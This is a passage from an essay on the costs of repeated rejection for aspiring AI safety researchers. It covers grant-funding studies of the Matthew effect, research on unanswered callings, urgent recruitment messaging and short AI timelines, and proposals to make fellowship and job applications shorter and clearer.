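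Scientists also go through repeated rounds of selection early in their careers. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied Dutch researchers who applied for a €250,000 grant soon after their doctorates. The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success. The funder ranked applicants by their review scores and funded those above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off had nearly identical scores, so whether they won was largely a matter of luck.

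| Later outcome | Narrowly missed the grant | Narrowly won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. But they did not have more publications or citations, so the grant had apparently not made them more productive. Bol and colleagues think the earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the money may have given winners time to write better proposals.

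The other reason for the gap is that people who had narrowly missed entered fewer of the later competitions, perhaps because they were discouraged or lacked the resources to prepare a strong proposal. They were no more likely to have left academia or the Netherlands.

The percentages in the table give a rough estimate of how much the difference in application rates mattered. Of those who narrowly missed and later applied for a mid-career grant, about 25 percent won one, compared with 44 percent of the narrow winners who applied. If those who missed had applied as often as the winners but kept their own success rate, about 15 percent of them would have won a later grant, which would have closed roughly 30 percent of the gap. If their extra applications had succeeded as often as the winners' did, about half the gap would have closed.

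Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) found that a narrow rejection also drove some scientists away. They compared junior researchers just above and below the cut-off for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health. A near miss was linked to a more than 10 percent chance of disappearing permanently from the agency's system. But the near-miss applicants who carried on later produced more influential papers than the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that an early setback can make people stronger.

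A simpler explanation is that the less successful losers are more likely to quit, which raises the average of those who remain. Suppose there are 100 people on each side of the cut-off, and in each group half will write papers that average 60 citations and half will write papers that average 40. If all the winners carry on but 20 of the less successful losers quit, the remaining losers will average 52.5 citations and the winners 50, even though rejection has not improved anyone's work.

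Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this problem by removing the least successful winners until the same share of each group remained. The people who had narrowly missed still did better than the remaining winners. But that correction isn't enough if rejected scientists tend to apply again only when their work is going well, while winners apply again regardless.

A much larger study has since tested both findings on more than 100,000 applications to 14 funding programmes in four countries. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science funding holds true*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), reports that early winners went on to win more grants, mostly because they applied more often. But there was little reliable evidence that rejection made anyone a better researcher. Near the cut-off, rejected applicants who reapplied had more influential papers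 than successful applicants, but RoRI thinks this is probably because people whose work was going well were more likely to reapply. When the researchers included everyone near the cut-off, even those who hadn't reapplied, the two groups' later papers were about equally influential.

The advantage of a narrow win was also much smaller than in the Netherlands. Twenty percent of narrow winners won a later grant, compared with 18 percent of those who narrowly missed, a difference that could be due to chance. For an applicant of average quality, the estimated chance of applying again within five years was 36 percent after a success and 29 percent after a rejection. Some of the rejected scientists may have applied elsewhere, which the study would have missed because it followed people only within a single funder. Similarly, someone rejected by MATS could apply to Pivotal, and MATS's records would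 show only that they had not reapplied to MATS.

These results are the best available evidence that rejection itself, and not just a lack of ability, can discourage people from trying again. However, they concern a single rejection, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a tenth or twentieth. They also don't show whether stopping was a mistake, since a scientist who skips the next competition may lose money and prestige but gain several weeks for research.

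The stakes also differ. People who narrowly missed a Dutch grant already had doctorates, and many could evidently stay in academia without it. A beginner who narrowly misses a fellowship may lose that year's only chance to work under a mentor who could recommend them. But someone who wins a fellowship later gets the same chance, and a ten-week placement can hardly shape a career as much as €250,000 of research money.

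Returning applicants to MATS did better than first-time applicants, but that is weak evidence that rejection strengthens people. To test the idea, MATS would need to follow everyone it turned down, including those who never applied again.

Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came, so that people with good proposals don't wrongly conclude that trying again is hopeless. RoRI recommends the same. In AI safety, applicants who nearly succeeded and applicants who had no chance often get the same rejection letter, so they have to guess how close they came.

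### Unanswered callings

Failing to get a job may hurt more if a person feels meant to do it. In psychology, a calling is a strong sense that one is meant to do a particular kind of work, and it is "unanswered" if the person works in another field. Gazica and Spector (2015) surveyed 378 American professors online and compared those with an unanswered calling to those with no calling.

Gazica told Bay News 9, a Florida television channel, that professors who were following a calling were more engaged in their work and less likely to leave. Professors with no calling fared just as well. Those with an unanswered calling did worse than both groups and reported more fatigue, among other symptoms. Gazica had found a similar pattern in *Unanswered Occupational Calling* (2013), which developed a questionnaire on the subject. People with a stronger unanswered calling tended to report more distress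 and physical symptoms and less satisfaction with their jobs and lives.

If unanswered callings cause this unhappiness, someone who can't get the work they care about can be worse off than if they had never wanted it. But The Psychologist, a magazine published by the British Psychological Society, pointed out that an unhappy person may start to imagine that they were born to do something else. A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the unhappiness or the unanswered calling came first. In 2020, another team tried to repeat the result with a nationally representative sample of 445 full-time workers. Answered callings were again associated with benefits, but the results for unanswered callings differed from those of the earlier studies.

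The professors are a fairly good comparison for aspirants who already have jobs. Both groups are highly educated, and both may have jobs that other people envy but wish they were doing something else. The main difference is that aspirants in prolonged rejection have tried many times to answer the calling and been turned away, while some of the professors may never have tried.

In a longer study, *When the stars align*, Tosti-Kharas and Dobrow (2021) followed 508 people with an interest in music for 11 years. The participants' outcomes depended on both the strength of their calling and whether they ended up pursuing it. This suggests that asking aspiring researchers only how much they care about AI safety would not reveal who is likely to be unhappy later.

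A calling can also affect how long people keep trying. Dobrow and Tosti-Kharas (2012), in *Listen to your heart?*, surveyed 450 amateur musicians four times over seven years and asked whether they would ignore a trusted mentor who advised them not to pursue music professionally. Musicians with a stronger calling were more willing to ignore the advice, and an early calling predicted this equally well six weeks, three and a half years and seven years later. A single survey of 131 business students found the same pattern, so it isn't limited to the arts.

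Dobrow and Heller (2014) found in *Siren song?* that young musicians with stronger callings rated their own ability more highly, regardless of their actual ability, and that these higher ratings led them to pursue music professionally. If aspiring AI safety researchers behave similarly, those who feel the strongest calling may also be the most likely to overestimate their chances and keep spending their savings.

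These studies don't show that ignoring a mentor is a mistake. In the 2012 study, people said what they would be willing to do, which may differ from what they did when a mentor discouraged them. Mentors can also be wrong, as was the one who discouraged a newcomer at the 2015 workshop. Even MATS's full application data only weakly predict how mentors will rate its fellows, so an adviser who has spoken to someone for an hour is unlikely to do much better.

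It is also unclear how many aspirants have a calling in the musicians' sense, a consuming passion for the activity itself. Some enjoy the research, but rmoehn spent four years on alignment because he thought he should, and was relieved to return to programming, which he liked. People driven mainly by duty might give up more readily than a devoted musician and be happier for it, or they might feel guilty in any other job.

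## How urgent recruitment messages could raise the costs

An aspiring researcher's sense of duty may come partly from how the field recruits. Careers advisers and training programmes tell newcomers that the danger is enormous, that hardly anyone is working on it and that there may be only a few years left. This urgency messaging could make prolonged rejection more expensive and more painful, though nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

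### The messages and their cautions

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it also covered many other causes. In 2025 it shifted its efforts to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the organisation argued that AGI could plausibly arrive within a decade, that people had done fairly little to reduce the risks, and that there was still time to influence the technology before laws and norms became fixed. It concluded that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now involved AGI, and it planned to do more headhunting and to approach promising people directly.

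80,000 Hours has since lengthened its timeline. When it first announced the change on the EA Forum, it thought companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. In early 2026 it revised the date on its website to "within the next decade", because it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period a better than even chance.

In May 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, told Zershaaneh Qureshi on the organisation's podcast how people could move into AI risk work within months. He first cited a prediction by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who saw a 60 percent chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Todd advised people to read 11 essential texts, take a BlueDot course, choose a type of work, ask target organisations what they need, apply widely and complete a project to show employers. He thought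 that people with no background in AI could get jobs in operations, communications or policy "in just a couple of months".

Recruiters also describe the field as talent-constrained, meaning that a shortage of suitable people holds it back more than a shortage of money. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and support people in the field, wrote "Our bottleneck isn't funding or ideas, it's people" when they announced a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists in spring 2026.

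Another message went to technology workers after layoffs at Meta in 2026. Its author, Jen, had left Google the year before and now organises an EA group in San Francisco. Jen wrote that trillions were going into faster AI development, while only about 1,000 people and $50 million were working to make AI safe. A commenter replied that the big cloud companies spent about $500 billion on capital projects in 2025, including some unrelated to AI. The commenter added that one team at Coefficient Giving had made $140 million in grants that year, and thought total spending on safety could plausibly exceed $1 billion. On the commenter's figures, development gets about 500 times as much money as safety, compared with at least 20,000 times on Jen's. This still supports Jen's general point, but the message greatly exaggerated the gap.

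Jen's estimate of 1,000 people is close to the 1,100 full-time posts reported in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. But Kairos and Constellation described a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, so recruiters disagree about how small the field is.

These messages come with cautions. 80,000 Hours called its new strategy a bet that might not pay off, and still did not think everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI. It told readers to consider their personal situation and how well the work suited them. Todd described three possible timelines, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and said not everyone needed to plan for the shortest. The podcast page recommends a three-month guide to the move by an 80,000 Hours adviser, who warned that people without much relevant experience might first need a year in another job. Jen told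 laid-off workers to apply for safety jobs "in parallel, not instead", and expected the search to be about as hard as the one they already faced.

None of these cautions gives the reader a figure for how many applicants get jobs. The argument that urgency messaging raises the costs of rejection has four premises:

1. The messages lead people to give up income or study sooner.
2. They add applicants faster than openings, so each applicant's chance falls.
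3. They make a rejection feel like a moral failure or a loss of precious time.
4. They discourage fallback plans, because a distant future counts for less.

Each could be true without the others. Someone who keeps a well-paid job might lose no money and still feel guilty after every rejection.

### Leaving work or study early

Some students have left university because of AI. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, dropped out because she feared AGI might kill her before she could graduate, according to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, a news story based on Forbes interviews. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and has no plans to return to MIT. The student who wrote *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* was leaving Stanford after about a year of taking the alignment problem seriously, also because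 they expected AGI soon.

In *How do I plan my life*, another student, due to graduate in 2028, wondered whether to drop out or at least stop studying computer science, partly because the job market looked so competitive. The student cited industry experts and prediction markets, including one market that gave AGI a 48 percent chance of arriving before 2028. One person who replied strongly advised almost anyone who wanted a high-impact career against dropping out without an excellent alternative. The discussion also included a warning that an AI could meet the criteria of a popular forecasting question on AGI and still be unable to do all the work of a middle manager or a plumber.

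These cases show that beliefs about AI can change what people do, but they don't show that recruiters caused those beliefs. The undecided student was relying on public forecasts. People also pick up fear of AI from the news, and the advice to leave university sometimes comes from AI companies. In November 2026 Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that promising students should drop out and join AI labs immediately, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. He wasn't recruiting for safety work, and he called this his most controversial opinion.

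The most direct report of pressure comes from a LessWrong discussion about doing safety work without waiting for a job. One participant reported seeing people pressured to quit their jobs or studies, and feeling that they weren't committed enough if they stayed. For some, quitting would have put their whole family in financial trouble. The participant gave no numbers and didn't say who had applied the pressure. But others in the discussion advised anyone with dependants or without a safety net to concentrate on earning money.

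Many people who hear the messages don't quit their jobs. Marais continued her freelance work during her search, and the applicant in South Africa kept a job until MATS made an offer. Most of Jen's readers had already lost their jobs, so adding a few applications in response to a message cost them little income.

Leaving early can also work out well. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes a software engineer who expected in summer 2023 to need several years to build skills and contacts, but found a job in AI policy three months after quitting. The engineer came to think getting into policy was fairly easy for people who take initiative and accept some trade-offs, though the story might not apply to anyone else. The former developer in Canada, however, spent more than two years retraining for similar work and didn't get a single interview.

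People who leave their degrees early and succeed are easier to find than those who leave and don't succeed. Blair has a job that makes her story worth reporting, and Brown based his advice partly on people he had hired before they finished their degrees.

This premise is therefore plausible for some people, especially students and those whose friends share their timelines. There is no good evidence on how many people it affects or how many of them would have left anyway.

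### More applicants for each opening

If the number of places is fixed, every extra applicant means one extra rejection. Suppose a fellowship has 100 places and 2,000 applicants, so 5 percent get in. If a recruitment campaign brings in 500 more applicants, the acceptance rate falls to 4 percent and rejections rise from 1,900 to 2,400.

Who gets the extra rejections depends on how strong the newcomers are. If none of them is good enough, all 500 are rejected and the original applicants' chances don't change. If they are as good as everyone else, they take 20 of the 100 places, and 20 of the original 2,000 applicants miss out on places they would otherwise have won. The campaign may also improve the fellowship's choice of applicants.

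Both situations seem to occur. According to Kairos and Constellation, an advertisement for a research job often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job often attracts no more than five, despite hundreds of applications. For the non-research jobs, extra applications mostly waste the newcomers' time. But a commenter on Jen's post described a recent hiring round in which their organisation had so many qualified candidates that it turned away people with exceptional talent and persistence. In that round, another good applicant would have reduced everyone else's chances.

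The number of openings has grown too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field had about 400 full-time posts in 2022, so the total grew by about 40 percent a year over the next three years. If vacancies rose at the same rate, the average applicant's chances would get worse only if the number of applicants grew even faster. That clearly happened at MATS between 2022 and 2026, but Pivotal thought acceptance rates across fellowships had been roughly level for two years.

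Urgent messages may also crowd research fellowships and leave other jobs harder to fill. Kairos and Constellation think anxiety about short timelines is one reason fewer people now aim for generalist work, along with the growth of research programmes and the loss of some entry points. Yet the alternative is also very small. The two organisations estimate that the fieldbuilding programmes that existed in spring 2026 led to only 5 to 10 hires a year.

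It is hard to tell how many applicants come because of recruitment and how many because of the news. Prometheus saw the competition grow after the release of ChatGPT, which was not part of any safety recruitment effort. On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to the risk then surged, and that the heads of leading AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. Applications may well have risen that autumn even without encouragement from careers advisers.

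Faster AI progress could also reduce the number of entry-level jobs, as employers interviewed by MATS Research expected. Some said that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding tools because they notice when the code is badly designed, while junior engineers often accept it uncritically and someone else has to rewrite it later. Progress that makes the work more urgent may therefore also make employers less willing to hire the people who respond to recruitment messages.

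### Rejection as a moral failure

A comment on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* describes how people can be trapped by thinking both that the world will burn unless people stop it and that they aren't good enough to help. Someone who believes the first may see a day off with their family as a personal failure. If they also believe the second, no amount of effort seems likely to be enough. A rejection letter would seem to confirm that they aren't good enough, and the danger would be just as great.

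This fits what Daystar Eld noticed among therapy clients, who took rejection harder when the job seemed especially important. But it is only one person's description of a state of mind, and nobody has counted how many applicants think this way.

In the post, the student instead blamed burnout on a community that keeps hinting to people that they might not be good enough and can't improve. An organisation could make applicants feel this way even if it stopped mentioning deadlines. People who feel guilty after a rejection may also have been inclined to guilt before they heard of AI safety.

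People who see their rejection as a moral failure also overestimate the harm it does. When an employer hires someone better instead, the work still gets done. If the employer chooses badly, the loss is only the difference between what the two candidates would have achieved. A job with dozens of qualified applicants will rarely go unfilled, but a message like "hardly anyone is working on this" can lead readers to think it will unless they take it.

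Urgency comforts some people because it gives them something to do. Todd told Qureshi that he feels a bit less stressed when he has worked out how he can help and is doing his best. He can even feel grateful to be alive at such an important moment. An applicant waiting for twenty replies gets less of this relief, though Todd also suggested ways to help without a new job, such as donating, correcting misconceptions about AI and building political support for a pause.

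People's motivation for doing the work may predict who suffers most. Another commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken* worried less about people who find the work exciting, even if they aren't yet good at it, than about those who feel obliged to do it by a vague dread. Excited people might improve and would at least enjoy trying, while those driven by dread might spend years in work they neither like nor do well, as rmoehn thought he had.

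### Savings and fallback plans

Slow career plans look worse when AI timelines are short. According to Landymore, Nikola Jurkovic, who had been active in Harvard's AI safety club, told Forbes that full automation of the economy was maybe five or six years away. If so, a student's career would be short, and each year in college would make it a year shorter.

In November 2026, Jurkovic suggested in *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027* that pupils could strike for a pause in AI development, holding a sign to ask what their education was for. But Jurkovic also told them to consider the damage to their schooling, since timelines might be long, and to talk to their parents first.

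80,000 Hours asked readers to consider favouring work that produces results sooner. It also largely stopped researching careers unrelated to AI, so someone who fails to enter AI safety will find less new advice there about working on another problem. But it kept its older articles online and referred readers to other careers organisations.

A few people apply the same reasoning to their savings. In the LessWrong discussion about working without a job, one person had spent five years working full time to try to reduce the danger from AI, without ever receiving a salary. They had used up most of their savings and thought this was acceptable because they didn't expect to need money after AI surpassed humans. The participant who described the pressure to quit also had short timelines, but pointed out that people still want their families to have food in the meantime.

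Spending savings on a search can look cheap. Suppose a person has 60,000 and believes there is an even chance that savings will soon stop mattering, because AI will have either killed everyone or made everything abundant. If they spend it all, their expected loss is half of 60,000, or 30,000.

But the expected loss of 30,000 is an average of two outcomes. In one future the person loses nothing that matters, and in the other they lose all 60,000 and still have rent to pay. Someone with 600,000 would have the same expected loss but would still have 540,000 after losing the 60,000, so the average doesn't show whether a person would be left with nothing.

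People who make this bet also share the same risk, unlike homeowners whose houses each have a separate chance of burning down. If 100 people make it, either all of them will need their savings or none will, rather than about 50. In the ordinary future, the field would contain 100 people who had spent 6 million in total and might all need help at once.

The calculation also assumes that AGI makes savings worthless, when it could make them more valuable. Todd cited a model by Epoch AI, a research organisation, in which wages rise tenfold even after full AGI, then crash some years later. A person could rebuild their savings during the boom, but anyone who didn't would badly need savings after the crash. The following table gives an invented example in which AI arrives in half of the possible futures but makes savings irrelevant in only half of those.

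| Value of savings | Chance | Loss from having spent 60,000 | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because money no longer matters | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Unchanged | 50% | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| Doubled, because wages have collapsed | 25% | 120,000 | 30,000 |

The expected loss is now 60,000, so the discount has disappeared. Nobody knows whether these probabilities are right, but a short timeline alone doesn't make it cheap to spend one's savings. A person also has to make assumptions about how AI will affect wages and prices.

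Todd's own advice also accounts for longer timelines. He told Qureshi that partial automation often raises wages and employment, and gave the example of American radiologists, who earn around $500,000 a year even though AI is good at reading images. He recommended skills that should stay valuable as automation spreads, such as management, relationships and judgement in messy situations. Someone who followed this advice would build career capital even if they never got a job in AI safety. The evidence that urgency makes people give up fallback plans comes from a few individuals, and at least some advisers are telling people to keep them.

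### If there really is little time

The urgency may be justified. AI progress in 2026 outran most forecasts, although Landymore reported doubts that AGI was close and signs that progress was slowing. 80,000 Hours changed its dates before most of the 2026 advances. If powerful AI is three years away, an adviser who tells people to take their time is misleading them, and a person who finishes a four-year degree first may enter the field too late.

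Even if the danger is urgent, quitting a job to work on AI safety doesn't always help. A software engineer who resigns and can't find a safety job has not reduced the danger any sooner, and has lost income that could have supported someone else's work. Quitting makes more sense for someone with a job offer, a funded project or a skill employers want.

The belief that the stakes are high makes people work hard and accept lower pay, but it also makes them anxious. A recruiter can't remove all of that anxiety without removing some of the motivation. Many people would also rather know about the danger even if it upsets them. A distressing message could be worth sending if it also brings in people who make the world safer.

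A similar argument supports encouraging people who will probably fail. One commenter on *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*, replying to the former aspirant who wished they had given up earlier, thought it was still better for more people to try and fail than to be told not to try. The commenter argued that people are bad at judging ability in advance, so the best test is to attempt the work, fail quickly and move on to something else.

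Suppose 100 people each give up 40,000 to try, and one of them does work worth 10 million to the world. Together they have given up 4 million, so the world gains 6 million overall, but the other 99 are each 40,000 poorer. The field can therefore be right to want all 100 to try, even if most of them regret it.

The result depends on how replaceable the successful person is. If someone else would have taken the same job and done work worth 9 million, the extra benefit is only 1 million, and the 100 attempts lose 3 million overall. If people stopped earlier, at a cost of 12,000 each, the total cost would fall to 1.2 million, but some might quit who would eventually have succeeded. Failed attempts can also harm others. Another person in that discussion warned that bad alignment work can do damage, and compared the field to medicine, which filters out most would-be doctors for that reason.

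### How a shortage produces rejections

Organisations can reject hundreds of applicants and still have a real shortage of skilled people. For example, a research organisation with five senior researchers, each able to supervise three juniors, can employ 15 juniors whether 50 or 600 people apply. If 600 apply, it rejects 585 of them and remains short of talent because it needs another senior researcher. Hiring one would create three more junior jobs.

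The shortage of supervisors that employers described to MATS Research sometimes held organisations back even when they had enough money to hire. Some larger organisations could have trained more people but couldn't get approval for extra staff. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had about 30 promising projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter, according to the summary of Todd's interview with Qureshi. At that rate, finishing them all would take roughly four to eight years.

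One person in the LessWrong discussion disputed this explanation, arguing that there aren't lots of senior jobs waiting for people to grow into and that the field doesn't have enough money. Kairos and Constellation expect funding to grow significantly over the next two to three years, which would help to show which explanation is right. Extra funding should soon lead to more junior jobs if money is the main obstacle, but if the main obstacle is a lack of supervision, vacancies for senior people will go unfilled first.

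### True messages and an applicant's own chances

Most urgent recruitment messages describe the field's needs, which is little help to an applicant who wants to know whether anyone will hire them before their money runs out. Similarly, a hospital can truthfully advertise that it urgently needs surgeons, but that doesn't help a first-year medical student find work.

| Message | What an applicant may conclude | What they would also need to know |
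|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone works on this | There must be plenty of openings | How many vacancies there are each year |
| The field is short of talent | Employers need people like me | Which skills and how much experience employers want |
| There are only a few years left | I should quit now | Whether quitting would improve my chances |
| People can move into the field in months | I will probably have a job within months | What share of people who try succeed, and how long the others search |

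The first conclusion is especially weak, though it is also especially tempting. A field with 1,100 jobs is neglected relative to the size of the danger, but because it employs so few people, few leave and create vacancies.

One EA Forum commenter complained that strong statements such as "we need talent" make it sound as if any reasonably skilled person can get a job, and that "just apply for funding" suggests the money will follow. Repeated rejection then disheartens people badly. The 2019 applicant made a similar complaint about claims of a talent shortage. Both complaints are about how people interpret the messages, so evidence of a real shortage doesn't answer them.

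People can also underestimate their chances. The software engineer who moved into policy within three months had thought every AI safety job was out of reach. A guide that gave only the average acceptance rate might have discouraged this person, while one that gave only the success story might encourage someone with no savings and much weaker prospects. A fair message would need to describe who succeeds as well as how many people do.

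### How researchers could test the argument

A randomised experiment could test whether urgency messaging causes harm. An introductory course, for instance, could give all participants the same account of AI risk and randomly vary the careers material, keeping everything accurate. Half would read a version that stressed short timelines and the lack of people, and half would read a calmer version with the same facts. Within each half, some randomly chosen participants would also see the latest acceptance rates and typical search times.

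After six, twelve and twenty-four months, researchers would ask everyone, including those who had lost interest, about their jobs, studies, savings, applications and mood. They should also record who went on to do useful safety work, because a message that costs some people money may help others contribute sooner. Comparing the two versions would show whether the urgent one makes people quit earlier or take rejection harder. Adding acceptance rates would show whether knowing their chances protects people.

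If 10 percent of people who read the calmer version quit a job or degree within a year, and the urgent version raised this to 15 percent, the experiment would need about 700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A provider as large as BlueDot could find enough people among its own participants. The measured effect would probably be smaller than the total effect of urgency, because both groups would also hear urgent messages from the news and from friends.

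To test whether recruitment makes competition worse, recruiters would have to run campaigns in some cities or countries before others and compare how applications and local vacancies changed. Randomising individuals can't show this, because everyone applies for the same places. Remote jobs and international fellowships would make the results less clear. Employers could help by asking applicants what prompted them to apply and publishing the answers each year, along with the number of vacancies.

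## Proposed changes to recruitment and hiring

Most proposals for improving AI safety hiring aim to make each rejection less burdensome, quicker or more useful to the applicant. They would create no new jobs, so employers would still turn away about as many people. In 2024 Ávila made ten recommendations to employers: shorter first stages, earlier decisions, clear criteria, statistics on past applicants, scoring by several people who don't see names, paid work tests, plain rules on citizenship, a reply to everyone, clear terms for sharing applicants' data, and a sentence of feedback for those who want it. Ávila insisted, however, that bad hiring practices weren't to blame for the 18 rejections. Other applicants have since added ideas, and some organisations have tried a few of them.

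### Past numbers and real criteria

Applicants with almost no chance of acceptance could save many hours if they knew their odds in advance. Publishing figures on how many applicants succeed takes an organisation little work, because it already has them. MATS has published how many applicants reached each stage, and Pivotal gives its acceptance rate in its call for applications. Neither seems to have reported whether this changed who applies.

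Statistics about successful applicants are harder to interpret. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, by a MATS fellow, proposes that fellowships publish their past fellows' education, technical background and earlier safety work, so that promising people apply and others don't. But someone who replied to Ávila pointed out that an employer may give no weight to a doctorate and still hire many people who have one, because people who like research tend to get doctorates. Good candidates without one might see the statistics and give up for no reason.

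"Most of our staff have doctorates" can be true whether or not a doctorate helps applicants get hired. Suppose an employer hires one in 50 applicants. If most applicants have doctorates and the degree makes no difference, most of the people hired will have one. But if the employer hires one in ten applicants with a doctorate and one in 100 without, people with doctorates make up only a ninth of applicants and 56 percent of those hired. The success rate of each group would be more informative. Ávila eventually asked for something simpler, that employers name what they want, such as a year of independent research.

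Unstated criteria can lead organisations to reject even well-qualified people. In *AMA with recruiters at impact-focused orgs* (2025), a public question-and-answer session, Calum Richards, a recruiter at the charity evaluator GiveWell, described being rejected by an organisation for showing too little commitment to EA after nearly ten years in the movement. Richards hadn't known that the application needed to mention this involvement. Visa rules are even easier to state. XLab, a programme at the University of Chicago, told Ávila that it often rejected people before the interview because their applications didn't indicate US citizenship or a student visa.

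Clear criteria alone are not enough, however, because for most of the jobs Richards handles, more than 100 applicants look plausibly qualified at the first review.

### The wording of adverts

Many job adverts tell people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement. This may bring in able people who underrate themselves, like the software engineer who moved quickly into AI policy. It also encourages people who have no chance. Ávila complained that some employers write "when in doubt apply" but mostly hire people with doctorates. Denis, who replied to Marais, wanted employers to drop the invitation and set strict criteria, so that people would make fewer applications, each with a better chance of success.

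Strict criteria work only if the employer can describe the right person. In the same discussion, Ben West, the hiring manager who wanted to attract "highly skilled generalists", had considered five ways to do this and saw a problem with each.

| Approach | West's objection |
|---|---|
| Put "senior" in the job title | Talented young people don't apply, and less talented people with long careers do |
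| "If you can do X, apply" | Without an objective test of X, this mostly measures confidence |
| "If you have done X, apply" | It excludes people who could do the work but have never had the chance |
| "Highly skilled generalist" | It sounds pretentious and also measures confidence |
| Ask trusted contacts for names | It reaches nobody outside the manager's own circle |

Brittany Miller objected to West's comments on age, having attended a BlueDot session where many would-be generalists believed they faced age discrimination. West replied that they weren't reluctant to hire older people and only wanted a word for skill that didn't also imply years of service. Mark Aiken proposed "specialist", as in "HR specialist", with a precise list of duties. Aiken would apply for an HR manager job with a loose description, but would skip one that mentioned compliance in several countries. Aiken's proposal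 helps when a job belongs to a known profession, but less so when a small organisation wants someone to do a bit of everything.

Encouraging more people to apply can give an employer more able candidates, but it can also waste more unsuitable applicants' time. In an invented example, 50 able people and 1,000 unsuitable ones see an advert for one job. If the advert sets strict criteria, 25 of the able people and 200 of the unsuitable ones apply. If it encourages everyone, 45 able people and 555 unsuitable ones apply. The employer gains 20 able candidates, but another 355 people apply with no chance of success. Together, those 355 people would spend 710 hours on a two-hour form, or about 89 hours on a 15-minute one.

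Encouraging people to apply is much easier to justify when the first stage is short. Employers could also make the encouragement more honest. Ávila suggested wording such as "we expect most successful applicants to have X", followed by the exceptions the employer would consider. Employers could add how often they have made such exceptions, since a sensible reader would decide differently after reading "two of our last 15 hires" than after reading "nobody yet". No AI safety employer seems to have tested two versions of an advert against each other, though any large programme could do so.

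### Shorter forms and later tests

Ávila found that first-stage applications often took two to four hours. Ávila thought a quick first round should check only whether someone can legally work for the organisation, has the minimum experience and understands its mission. Denis wanted forms that take five to ten minutes.

Some programmes already ask applicants for much less time than others. yeedrag recorded the hours spent applying to several fellowships in 2025. The figure for Astra, a fellowship run by Constellation, leaves out a two-hour coding test that yeedrag had already taken for MATS.

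| Programme | Hours on first application | Hours on later stages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 17 | 5 | No offer |
| Astra | 3 | 12.5 | Offer |
| SPAR (part-time, online) | 8 | 1 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 2 | 2 | Withdrew before final interview |
| ERA | 2 | 1.5 | Offer |

yeedrag liked ERA's process best. After the form, applicants recorded five-minute answers to set questions, and those who passed had an hour-long interview with a person. MATS took far longer because yeedrag spent 13 hours on mentor-specific questions. The one to two hours MATS advertises may be enough for the opening form, but applicants who get further will probably spend more.

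After building its calculator, which showed that time was a large part of the burden for many applicants, Pivotal shortened its application form. Most people now need less than an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor they choose, so someone who chooses three mentors would need up to two and a half hours.

One person who replied to Ávila had heard from at least two organisations that long application forms do some good by getting several hundred people to spend an hour thinking about AI safety. Some hiring managers also treat the effort as a sign that a person wants the job. But Anaeli V. (2026), in *What Happens After the Career Advice*, argues that language models have weakened this signal. Applicants who have to rewrite the same answer for five employers are tempted to let a model do it, and overloaded recruiters may then use models to read the answers. XLab said that another common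 reason for rejection was answers that seemed to come from ChatGPT.

A more serious problem is that a reviewer learns little from a 15-minute form that isn't already in the CV. An employer that then has to cut 600 applicants to 60 may rely more on famous universities and previous employers. Several people Michaels interviewed already thought a lack of elite credentials was holding them back.

Some employers begin with a test. A job seeker who commented on Anaeli V.'s post described a process that required a CV, a realistic work task and a short video, but no cover letter. Only 47 percent of applicants submitted the task. This left the employer with fewer applications to assess, but nobody knows whether the other applicants were weak, uninterested or too busy with a job.

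Ávila's alternative is to ask applicants for more time only as their chances improve. If 600 people apply and the employer gives them all a three-hour task, they spend 1,800 hours in total. If a 15-minute form first reduces them to 100, the total falls to 450 hours. Even if the easier form attracts twice as many applicants and 100 still advance, the total rises only to 600 hours, though the employer has 1,200 forms to read.

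Tests late in the hiring process can still put people off. In the recruiters' session, an experienced professional with a family said they had lost enthusiasm for a job after learning that it required a seven-hour paid test. Evan Vandermeer, a recruiter at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), replied that a test for some complicated jobs might keep producing useful information for seven or eight hours, but agreed that employers should keep asking whether a shorter one would do. Vandermeer's colleague Phil Zealley said the organisation had begun using one test instead of two where it could.

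Paying 30 candidates $40 an hour for a four-hour test would cost $4,800, a small amount compared with a year's salary. The money would ease financial strain for unemployed candidates, but it wouldn't give parents more free time to take the test. A parent of a preschooler suggested to Ávila that employers at least let candidates with a good reason finish an early test in more than one sitting.

### Faster decisions

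Many fellowships finish selecting fellows in May, when American students are about to graduate. Ávila wanted earlier decisions so that rejected students would have time to apply elsewhere and accepted ones could find housing. This would reduce worry and the risk of a summer without income. Programmes would have to start selecting sooner, possibly before they had confirmed their mentors or funding.

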